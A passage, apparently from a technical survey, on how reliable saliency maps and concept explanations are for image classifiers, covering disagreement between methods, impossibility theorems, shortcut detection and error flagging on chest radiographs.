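They also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. All five main concepts for "bathroom", including toilet and bathtub, were harder to recognise than a bathroom. The median recognition score, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. It would be odd for a network to recognise bathrooms by first finding bathtubs if it is worse at finding bathtubs. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the class scores come from a network trained on those classes, while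 the concept scores come from a linear model added to an existing network.

Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. With 8 concepts, they predicted the network's output correctly 65% of the time, only slightly more often than with example pictures instead (60%). Ramaswamy and colleagues treat 32 as an upper limit, and a shorter list is probably better given the recognition rates.

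### How to look for what is missing

1. **Explain each label separately.** If the network can give several labels, make a map for each one. For several objects of the same class, cover all but one and check whether the label stays the same, then do the same for the others.

2. **Hide the highlighted region and explain again.** If the label stays the same, the rest of the picture contains another sufficient region, and a new explanation may find it. Continue until the label changes. For the head-or-body classifier, the first map marks the head. Hiding it leaves "dog" in place, and the next map marks the body. For the classifier that requires both, hiding the head changes the label at once. Repeat the test with another fill. The new label can be informative too. When Kelly and Chockler hid the complete explanation for "ladybug", the network answered "leaf beetle".

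3. **Hide the parts one at a time as well.** Suppose a classifier needs the head and either the body or the tail, and the first explanation is {head, body}. Hiding both changes the label, and the search ends without finding {head, tail}. Hiding only the body keeps the label and leads to the tail.

4. **Search for several sufficient regions.** MULTEX and the attention graphs do this directly, and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* applies the same kind of search to superpixels. With Anchors, one can modify the software to keep every short rule that reaches the precision threshold, instead of only one. Each region should then face several fills. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of sufficient region that has to keep the label under all of them. A report should say how many regions the search was allowed to return, since a search that stops at ten can't show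 that there are only ten.

5. **Separate concepts that share a place by editing the picture.** Smooth away the golf ball's dimples but keep its outline, then put the dimples on a cube, and compare the class scores. If such edits aren't practical, use a concept-based method with a short list of concepts and at least two sets of example pictures. If "dimples" ranks first with one set and last with the other, the ranking depends too much on the examples to say which concept the network used.

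## Handling explanations that disagree

Two explanation methods often highlight different parts of the same photograph, which doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. The difference may also be smaller than it appears, because the usual measures of overlap depend heavily on the threshold the user chooses for the heat map.

### Measuring the disagreement

A common measure of overlap between two highlighted regions is intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 cells. A user keeps the 20 brightest cells of a Grad-CAM map and compares them with an anchor that covers 30 cells. If the two regions share 10 cells, the IoU is 10/(20 + 30 − 10) = 10/40 = 0.25.

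Regions of 20 and 30 cells can't have an IoU above 20/30, or 0.67, so their IoU can make agreement look worse than it is. Random regions of those sizes would share 6 cells on average, for an IoU of about 0.14.

The cut-off matters even more. Suppose the heat map's ten brightest cells all lie outside the anchor, the next ten all lie inside it, and the anchor's other 20 cells rank somewhere in the top 60. The top ten cells then include none of the anchor, the top 20 include a third of it, and the top 60 include all of it.

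| Heat map cells kept | Shared with the anchor | IoU | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The same two explanations can look completely opposed or fairly similar, depending on the cut-off. One way to avoid using a cut-off is to repeatedly pick a random cell inside the anchor and another outside it, and measure how often the inside cell is brighter on the heat map. A result of one half means that brightness is unrelated to whether a cell is in the anchor.

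The usual measures of agreement between two heat maps are top-k overlap and rank correlation. Top-k overlap is the number of features in both maps' top k, divided by k, so it requires choosing a cut-off. Rank correlation uses the whole map, so on a photograph with 50,000 pixels it mostly reflects the order of pixels that neither map highlights.

### How much methods disagree on images

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw importance values from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

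The team then measured disagreement for a ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. One of the six methods was KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to credit each feature with its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could be revealed. KernelSHAP estimates these credits much as LIME computes its weights, but differs in how much each altered copy counts.

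LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-k overlap of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Neither result is strong evidence about methods in general. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods, and here they also used the same superpixels, taken from VOC's object outlines. Such outlines usually divide a photograph into only a few regions, and two rankings of a few regions agree much more easily than two rankings of 50,000 pixels. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, while SmoothGrad does not. In the same paper's tests on tabular data, the gradient methods split into two groups according to whether they include this kind of multiplication. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input,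 and most of the disagreement was between the groups.

In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared nine explanation methods on a ResNet-50. On Pascal VOC, the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. How weak this agreement is depends on how much of the image the highlights cover. If each covers a fraction p at random, the expected IoU is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.11 when p is a fifth and 0.33 when p is a half. An IoU of 0.4 would therefore be well above chance for small highlights but barely above it for large ones.

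*Evaluation of Similarity of Image Explanations Produced by SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM* (Yavtukhovskyi and Tretynyk, 2025), a third comparison, used a ResNet-18 on breast cancer images and a VGG-16 on ImageNet. The methods' explanations overlapped by less than half on average, and their similarity varied considerably with the dataset or model.

None of these three studies includes Anchors, so they don't show how often a Grad-CAM map and an anchor conflict. Anyone using both has to measure the rate of conflict on their own classifier.

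### Two correct explanations can disagree

A conflict between two explanations would prove an error only if both methods measured the same thing. Take the linear score 3x₁ + x₂ again, with pixel values x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −2.7 | −0.1 |

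All three rows are correct. The gradient gives the effect of brightening each pixel slightly. The second row divides up the difference between this image's score (1.2) and a black image's score (0). The third row does the same for a white image, whose score is 4. Changing the baseline reversed the order of the pixels and their signs, although the model and the image stayed the same.

Grad-CAM and Anchors can disagree completely without either being wrong. In the earlier example, where the score is the larger of the head's 3 points and the body's 2, Grad-CAM marks only the head because the head sets the score. If 2 points are enough for the label "dog", Anchors may return {body}, because the body alone keeps the label. The IoU is then zero, and each explanation omits a part that the other includes.

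*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states as a principle that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, their path from baseline to image, their altered images, and their definition of a missing feature. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects those choices. The survey treats Anchors as a boundary case because a rule doesn't give each feature a score. Grad-CAM and Anchors can't meet this condition at all, so a conflict between them is never enough to show that one has failed.

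The principle is a good warning, but it goes too far, because a disagreement between explanations can reveal something about the model when the user knows what each method measures. In the dog example, the user needs both the Grad-CAM map on the head and the anchor on the body to see that the classifier can recognise the dog from its body, even though the head determines the score.

### What complete and linear methods cannot show

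*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a high importance value from SHAP or integrated gradients, two popular methods, can be a very unreliable sign that changing the feature would change the output, although people often treat it as one.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method, such as integrated gradients, divides the difference between the classifier's output on the image and its output on a baseline among the pixels. A method is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel's importance depends only on its own function.

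A pixel's importance can satisfy completeness without showing how the score responds to small changes in brightness. Suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 0.5, the baseline is black, and the score is 0 at black and 2 at 0.5. Completeness requires the pixel's importance to be 2 − 0 = 2, whether the score is rising or falling steeply at 0.5. If the score were 2 at both points, the importance would be zero, even if the slightest change in brightness made the score drop sharply. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels.

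Now suppose a user wants to tell two local behaviours apart, such as a rising score and a falling one, by looking only at the importance values. The user's specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and the sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin and ignoring the explanation already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

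The theorem has two conditions. First, the pixel must be able to vary around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user cares about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition.

This result concerns the worst case over all such models. It does not show how often the methods mislead on networks that people train in practice, and it does not cover Grad-CAM or Anchors. It also does not apply to plain gradients when the changes are sufficiently small, because plain gradients can then reliably distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one.

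In the construction behind the theorem's proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature the same importance, and that value gives no information about how the model behaves near the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is therefore wrong to describe the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the explanations showed which direction of change raised the output and which pixels the output was most sensitive to. On images, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

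For someone looking at a highlighted dog's head, the image result is weaker than it sounds, because a single pixel rarely matters much in a photograph and people read heat maps by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test them.

Their alternative is to query the model directly. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, then n random queries find it with probability

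1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

They never produce a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance for one pixel. A watermark of ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 queries by the paper's estimate, because in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Checking a whole photograph this way is therefore impossible in practice. But a user with a specific question, such as whether the label stays the same without the watermark, can cover the watermark and run the classifier a few times.

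### When an explanation rules nothing out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. The user starts with a set of functions that the model might be, and the prediction narrows this set. An explanation is informative if it narrows the set further, enough to rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

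| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size | Functions whose gradient has limited size and can't change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |

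Surprisingly, an anchor rule with a precision of 0.95 doesn't rule out any pattern of labels on a finite sample of inputs if the classifier can be a very deep tree. Such a tree can single out tiny regions of the input space, so it can give the sample any labels and still have a precision of 0.95 over all inputs that meet the rule. This argument fails for perfect precision, because every input that meets the rule must then have the same label.

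An explanation is "uninformative" here unless it makes some pattern impossible, not just unlikely. If 20 random inputs meet a rule with a precision of 0.95, it is extremely unlikely that all 20 have a different label from the original, but the definition still allows it. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future work. For now, the theorem shows only that an imperfect anchor gives no certainty about other inputs. The anchor can still be a useful guide to what usually happens.

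The paper proves its results for tabular data and leaves open whether they extend to images. If similar results hold for images, collecting more highlights would not help, because any finite number of explanations is still uninformative for the complex models in the table (for anchors, only if the rules don't overlap). Knowing that the model is simple or smooth would help. Bhusal and colleagues made networks smoother, but they did not test whether the maps became more informative in this sense.

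### Averaging the maps

Averaging reduces random error. If LIME gives a different map on each run, the average of ten runs is a better estimate of what LIME would produce with unlimited samples.

Averaging maps from different methods is harder to justify. In the linear example, the gradients are 3 and 1, and the contributions from a black baseline are 0.3 and 0.9. After rescaling each map so that its largest value is 1, the first pixel has values of 1 and 0.33, and the second has 0.33 and 1. Both pixels average 0.67. The combined map makes them look equally important, which is wrong both for a small change in brightness and for the comparison with a black image.

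Somani and Prasad also advise against plain averaging, because it can produce a blurry map that doesn't follow the object's edges. Their weighted version gives more influence to maps that have concentrated highlights and resemble the combined map so far. They measured how well the results overlapped with the objects' outlines.

| Images | Best single method | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
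| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Underwater scenes (USIS10K) | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The combination helped on two collections and did much worse than Grad-CAM++ on the third. The maps were meant to help a separate program outline objects. Overlap is a fair test for that purpose, but it doesn't test faithfulness. If a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn, and one map correctly marks the lawn while three mark the dog, weighting by agreement would suppress the only correct map.

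*ConsensusXAI* measures whether one method gives similar explanations for different images of the same class, so despite its name it does not settle conflicts between methods. This measure could help a doctor see whether a classifier uses the same part of the retina in most patients. *ConsensusXAI* groups the heat maps into clusters and combines them. On retinal scans that the networks classified correctly, the combined maps were clearest with six clusters for one network and eight for another. Two clusters worked best for misclassified scans. Taking the maximum over the maps did not produce a meaningful result. A user who tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the clearest map is choosing by how plausible the map looks.

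### Choosing a winner

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations of a model for tabular data. The participants' reasons for preferring one explanation were mostly unrelated to the model. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. Participants preferred KernelSHAP in 66.7% of its comparisons and gradient times input in 7.0%. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

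A faithfulness score does not settle a disagreement between explanations. Deletion and insertion tests can rank the methods differently, so which method scores best can depend on the test. A score from one photograph is also a weak basis for choosing a method. It is better to decide what the explanation is for, choose a test that matches that purpose, and compare the methods on a few hundred other images before looking at the disputed one. Krishna and colleagues similarly suggest defining the goal of the explanation before choosing a method.

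### Why agreement is weak evidence

Somani and Prasad treat agreement as a sign of stability and suggest that a region is probably meaningful if diverse methods highlight it. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the methods have different weaknesses. Suppose two methods each mark an irrelevant region on 20% of images. Both fail on only 4% of images if their failures are independent, but they may fail on the same 20% if they share a weakness, in which case the second method adds no evidence.

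Explanation methods often share weaknesses, so a majority of them can be wrong. On the masked VGG-16 built by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a majority vote of the eight methods would have rejected HiResCAM, the only one that left the unused area blank. In tests by Kim and colleagues with letters and boxes, nearly all the methods did worst on the same kind of image. Integrated gradients with a black baseline and gradient times input both always give black pixels a score of zero, so their agreement about those pixels is not evidence that the pixels are unimportant.

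Agreement between Grad-CAM and Anchors is somewhat stronger evidence that a region matters to the prediction than agreement between two similar methods, because Grad-CAM and Anchors work so differently. But both may mark an animal's head and miss that the body would also have been enough for the same prediction.

### What to do with two conflicting highlights

1. **Make sure that both explain the same prediction.** Check the network, the image after cropping and resizing, and the class. Anchors explains the predicted label, while a user can make a Grad-CAM map for any class. For two heat maps, check also whether both use the class score or the probability.

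2. **Compare them on the same units.** For Grad-CAM and Anchors, average the heat map within each superpixel. Then measure the overlap at several cut-offs and compare it with chance. Some conflicts disappear at this stage.

3. **Run each method again.** Use new random samples for LIME or Anchors, and a larger number of them. If two anchors for the same photograph differ from each other as much as they differ from the heat map, the heat map is not the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking the output, the units, the baselines and the sampling error in this way before reporting a real disagreement.

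4. **Write down what each highlight is supposed to show.** For example, "the score depends on the head" and "the body is enough for the label" can both be true.

5. **Cover the regions and run the classifier.** Call the regions A and B, and leave out any cells they share. Cover A alone, B alone, and then both, with at least two different fills, and record the class scores as well as the labels.

| Label with A covered | Label with B covered | Label with both covered | Likely meaning |
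|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Changes | Either region can make up for the loss of the other |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The prediction needs both |
| Changes | Same | Changes | The prediction needs A but not B |
| Same | Same | Same | The rest of the picture is enough |

If the cells shared by the explanations matter, they can be tested separately from the rest. Showing the classifier each region alone then reveals whether that region is sufficient for the prediction. If the result changes with the fill used for the hidden pixels, the test is inconclusive.

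6. **Repeat the test on other photographs if the decision is about more than this one.** Someone who wants to use a dog classifier on beaches should cover the lawn in a few dozen pictures, whichever highlight turned out to be right for the first.

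## Using highlights to find shortcuts and wrong predictions

People use highlights to look for shortcuts and wrong predictions. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that nobody wants the classifier to use, such as a caption that happens to appear on many pictures of one class. Because a shortcut affects many images, someone can look through hundreds of highlights and find it even if only a few reveal it. Wrong predictions are harder to catch because the user has to decide whether to believe the classifier from one image and one highlight, without a label. Highlights have helped people find shortcuts, but in a very large test on chest radiographs, they added almost nothing to the classifier's own confidence as a warning of individual errors.

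### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known success involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that both recognised horses well, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading its master's behaviour. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the model one layer at a time, so that the pixels' values add up to the score.

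The neural network's maps marked the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small source tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked these tags for years. Accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

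Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures, which confirmed the shortcut the heat maps had suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so the team built SpRAy, a tool that groups similar maps within a class. For "horse" it found four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needs square inputs, so the software padded the borders of each photograph. Around aeroplanes the padding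 was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found the horse watermark again with a different kind of model, which learns to detect horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures. The model's maps also highlighted bars, grids and fences. The watermark was easier to find this time because it was already well known.

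Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort training images by whether they contained a shortcut. They had little data, and very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. Correction methods based on explanations still generally repaired the classifiers better than other methods did. The most consistent one adds edited training images that break the link between the shortcut and the label, and it doesn't need anyone to sort the images first.

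### When nobody knows what to look for

When a saliency map highlights text in the corner of an image, the shortcut is easy to spot. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating age from hand radiographs, grading arthritis from knee radiographs, and naming dog breeds. In each task, they added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

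To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they chose images that lacked the signal and that the network had not assigned to the class paired with it. They then added the signal and counted how many images switched to that class. They kept networks for which more than 85% switched. They also trained normal networks for comparison, and for these fewer than 10% switched with any of the signals.

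They then tested four gradient methods, but not Grad-CAM. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled a perfect map that marks only the tag, as measured by SSIM. An SSIM of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
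| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it nearly as strongly when the network ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient maps looked more like the tag when the network was not using it. A highlight on a tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on the tag, but is not enough on its own to reject a classifier.

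Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of such images, reasoning that similar maps would give the user no warning. Guided backpropagation's maps were fairly similar (0.64 to 0.75). The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so their maps did differ between the networks. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. The scores alone support this conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests, but it seems right in practice, because a user rarely has a normal network to compare with, and without that comparison the faulty network's map doesn't point to a hospital tag.

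All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the testers knew about it. TCAV, which scores concepts that the user supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the shortcut was missing from the list, the scores of the remaining concepts did not reveal it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew which shortcuts were possible. The table gives the median ratings for three of the four conditions.

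| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heat maps gave the faulty classifier a lower median rating than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. The maps made people less sure of the faulty classifier, which may be enough to start an investigation but not to stop a deployment.

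### Planted faults and a simple edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, also planted faults and checked whether explanations could find them. They retrained a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs after altering and relabelling a small fraction of them, so that it learned 12 false associations. Four used small pictures pasted into the photographs. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network predict "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four used a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, applied to the whole photograph. The last four used real objects, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to predict "cicada".

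The study tested 16 explanation methods only on triggers that were pasted pictures, using 100 photographs and two networks, a ResNet50 and a VGG19. Each method was given photographs that already contained the trigger, which is much more help than a user searching for an unknown fault would have. Each method's score was the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its heat map and the true outline of the pasted picture. An edge detector served as the baseline.

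Only occlusion, the sliding-square technique that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2014, consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The rest, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. The comparison did not include ordinary Grad-CAM.

However, this measure heavily penalizes maps that mark only part of the trigger. The pasted picture was 64 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so it covered about 8% of the area. A map that marked only the smiley's mouth, a tenth of the pasted picture, would have a correlation of about 0.30 with the true outline, even though it would lead any user straight to the smiley. An earlier analysis by the same team instead measured the average difference between the map and the outline, and nearly every method scored worse than a completely blank map.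 A blank map is wrong on only about 8% of the pixels, but it doesn't help anyone find a fault. Both results show that the maps are poor outlines of the trigger, but they don't show that people can't use the maps to find it.

Occlusion also had an advantage here, because a sliding patch suits a compact object of moderate size. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. The test therefore doesn't show that it would find a blurred background or a texture spread over the whole picture.

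Casper's wider criticism, which does not depend on these scores, is that a heat map explains an image the user already has, so it can't reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from the data. For example, no map of an ordinary photograph would show that the network labels images with smileys "bullfrog". If the user has photographs with smileys, looking at how the network labels them may reveal the fault just as well. Casper and colleagues prefer methods that construct new images to trigger a chosen answer. Those they tried found more faults with less help, but still left much room for improvement.

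The first half of this criticism is hard to answer. The second half applies better to planted faults than to the horse watermark. A smiley produces a wrong label that anyone can see, but the classifier labelled the watermarked horse images correctly, so nobody reading its answers would have noticed a problem. When a shortcut gives the right answer on all the available data, a heat map can add information that the predictions do not contain.

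### Adding up many maps

A shortcut that appears in a small share of images is easy to miss when viewing the maps one at a time. SpRAy can also split one shortcut into several clusters if its position varies, as it did with the tags in portrait and landscape photographs. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) therefore groups the highlights by what they fall on.

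1. A segmentation program outlines named parts of each image, such as "mane", "hooves" or "watermark".
2. For each part, the method averages the heat map over the part's pixels. If the part has Z pixels with map values A, its score is |ΣA|/Z.
3. It ranks the parts within each image, then averages the scores or the ranks over all the images.

To test this, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They varied the share of marked zebras and measured how much accuracy differed between clean and marked test pictures. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% of the zebras had a watermark, when the difference was 3.6 percentage points. The combined heat maps clearly ranked the watermark among the most important parts once about 15% of the zebras were marked. In the extreme case, the network used only the watermark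 and called every clean picture a horse. Its accuracy was 100% on marked pictures and 50% on clean ones.

This result is useful because real shortcuts are often rare, as with the horse tag, which was on only a fifth of the horse photographs. But the segmentation program looked for a list of 12 parts, and the researchers had included "watermark". Without that entry, the watermark could not have appeared by name in the table. Hinns and Martens accept that choosing the list takes expert oversight. Researchers can reduce the problem by including broad entries such as "background", "border" and "text", and by checking how much of each map falls outside every named part.

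A second experiment required a less precise guess. The training pictures showed people climbing on rock walls, diving under water and fishing at the water's surface. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on these pictures with one also trained on pictures of the same actions in other places. The person had more weight in the second network's maps for all three classes. But the person was the most important part in only one of the six combinations of network and class, so both networks still relied heavily on the surroundings.

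Once a user suspects a particular feature, they no longer need highlights to test it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps of images that contain the suspected feature, for the class associated with it, but their switching test is more direct. The user can add the feature to a few hundred images of other classes and count how many the classifier then assigns to the suspected class, then remove it from images that have it and record how far the score for that class falls. Both steps avoid the false alarms in the table of tag results.

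### Is this prediction wrong?

The second job is common in medicine, where software may show a heat map beside a diagnosis so that the doctor can check whether the classifier used a sensible part of the image. Researchers often check such maps only on correct predictions. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of chest radiographs, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, all from correctly classified images, and judged that 95% at least partly matched where they expected the abnormality. This review could not show whether the maps for wrong predictions look just as sensible. If they do, they don't help doctors find the mistakes.

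In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested whether saliency maps mark the right place on chest radiographs. They compared seven saliency methods with radiologists, using outlines by two other radiologists as the reference. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outline about 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and when a finding appeared in several places, they often marked one large area that covered them all. But on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's regions overlapped the reference more than the radiologists' did.

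Saporta and colleagues pointed out that their comparison could not distinguish bad maps from maps that faithfully show a classifier relying on something irrelevant. It also did not test whether a badly placed highlight means the prediction is wrong.

### Three sites and 303,768 decisions

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both on 25,554 test radiographs from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each a yes or no for one of up to 12 findings on one radiograph. About 86% of these decisions were on NIH radiographs, so the results for the new hospitals rest on much less data.

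Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive predictions (flags) were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

For 520 findings at Stanford, the team compared Grad-CAM directly with radiologists. The map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Results also varied widely by finding and site. DenseNet-121's brightest point fell inside the outline 96% of the time for an enlarged heart at the NIH, but only 5% of the time for thickening of the lining around the lungs in Hanoi.

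Each map was scored by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, calculated as the share of the map's total value inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's value, the score is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A uniform map scores 1. If sensible maps went with correct predictions, correct flags should score higher than wrong ones.

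Chapagai and colleagues compared the map's concentration with the margin, which is how far the network's output lies above the threshold for a yes. The first two columns of numbers below give the chance that a random correct flag scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much adding the map's concentration changed the result of a detector that already used two signs of confidence, the margin and how closely the network's answers agreed on the radiograph and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients and measured the change on other patients.

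| Site (DenseNet-121) | Margin | Map's concentration | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the map's concentration scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the confidence signals changed the result by less than 0.005 at every site. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, any improvement was at most 0.011 for either network at any site. The confidence signals were modest detectors on their own.

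LIME and SHAP maps gave similar results on smaller samples, with values near 0.5 for the transformer and the same improvement in Hanoi for DenseNet-121, so Grad-CAM alone does not explain the results. The map and the margin were almost unrelated for flagged findings, so the map was not merely repeating the margin. DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so its map only divides up a class score that the user already has. A confident false alarm means that the network detected strong evidence for the disease, located in the chest as it would be in a real case.

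### Keeping half of the flags

Hanoi was the only case in which DenseNet-121's map gave clear information about flags. The network raised 1,160 flags there, of which 656 (0.566) were wrong. Suppose the hospital has time to follow up only half of the flags.

| How the hospital chooses 580 flags | False-flag rate | Wrong flags kept | Correct flags kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.566 | about 328 | about 252 |
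| Most concentrated maps | 0.503 | about 292 | about 288 |
| Largest margins | 0.421 | about 244 | about 336 |

Choosing by the map avoids only about 36 of the wrong flags that a random choice would keep. Choosing by the margin avoids about 84 and doesn't require computing a heat map. At the NIH, choosing by the map slightly raised the false-flag rate, from 0.636 among all flags to 0.648 among the chosen half.

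At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector fitted there treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often correct, and the same detector did worse than one that ignored the map. Refitting it with labelled cases from Hanoi made it treat concentration as a sign of a correct flag, but still gave no clear improvement for flags.

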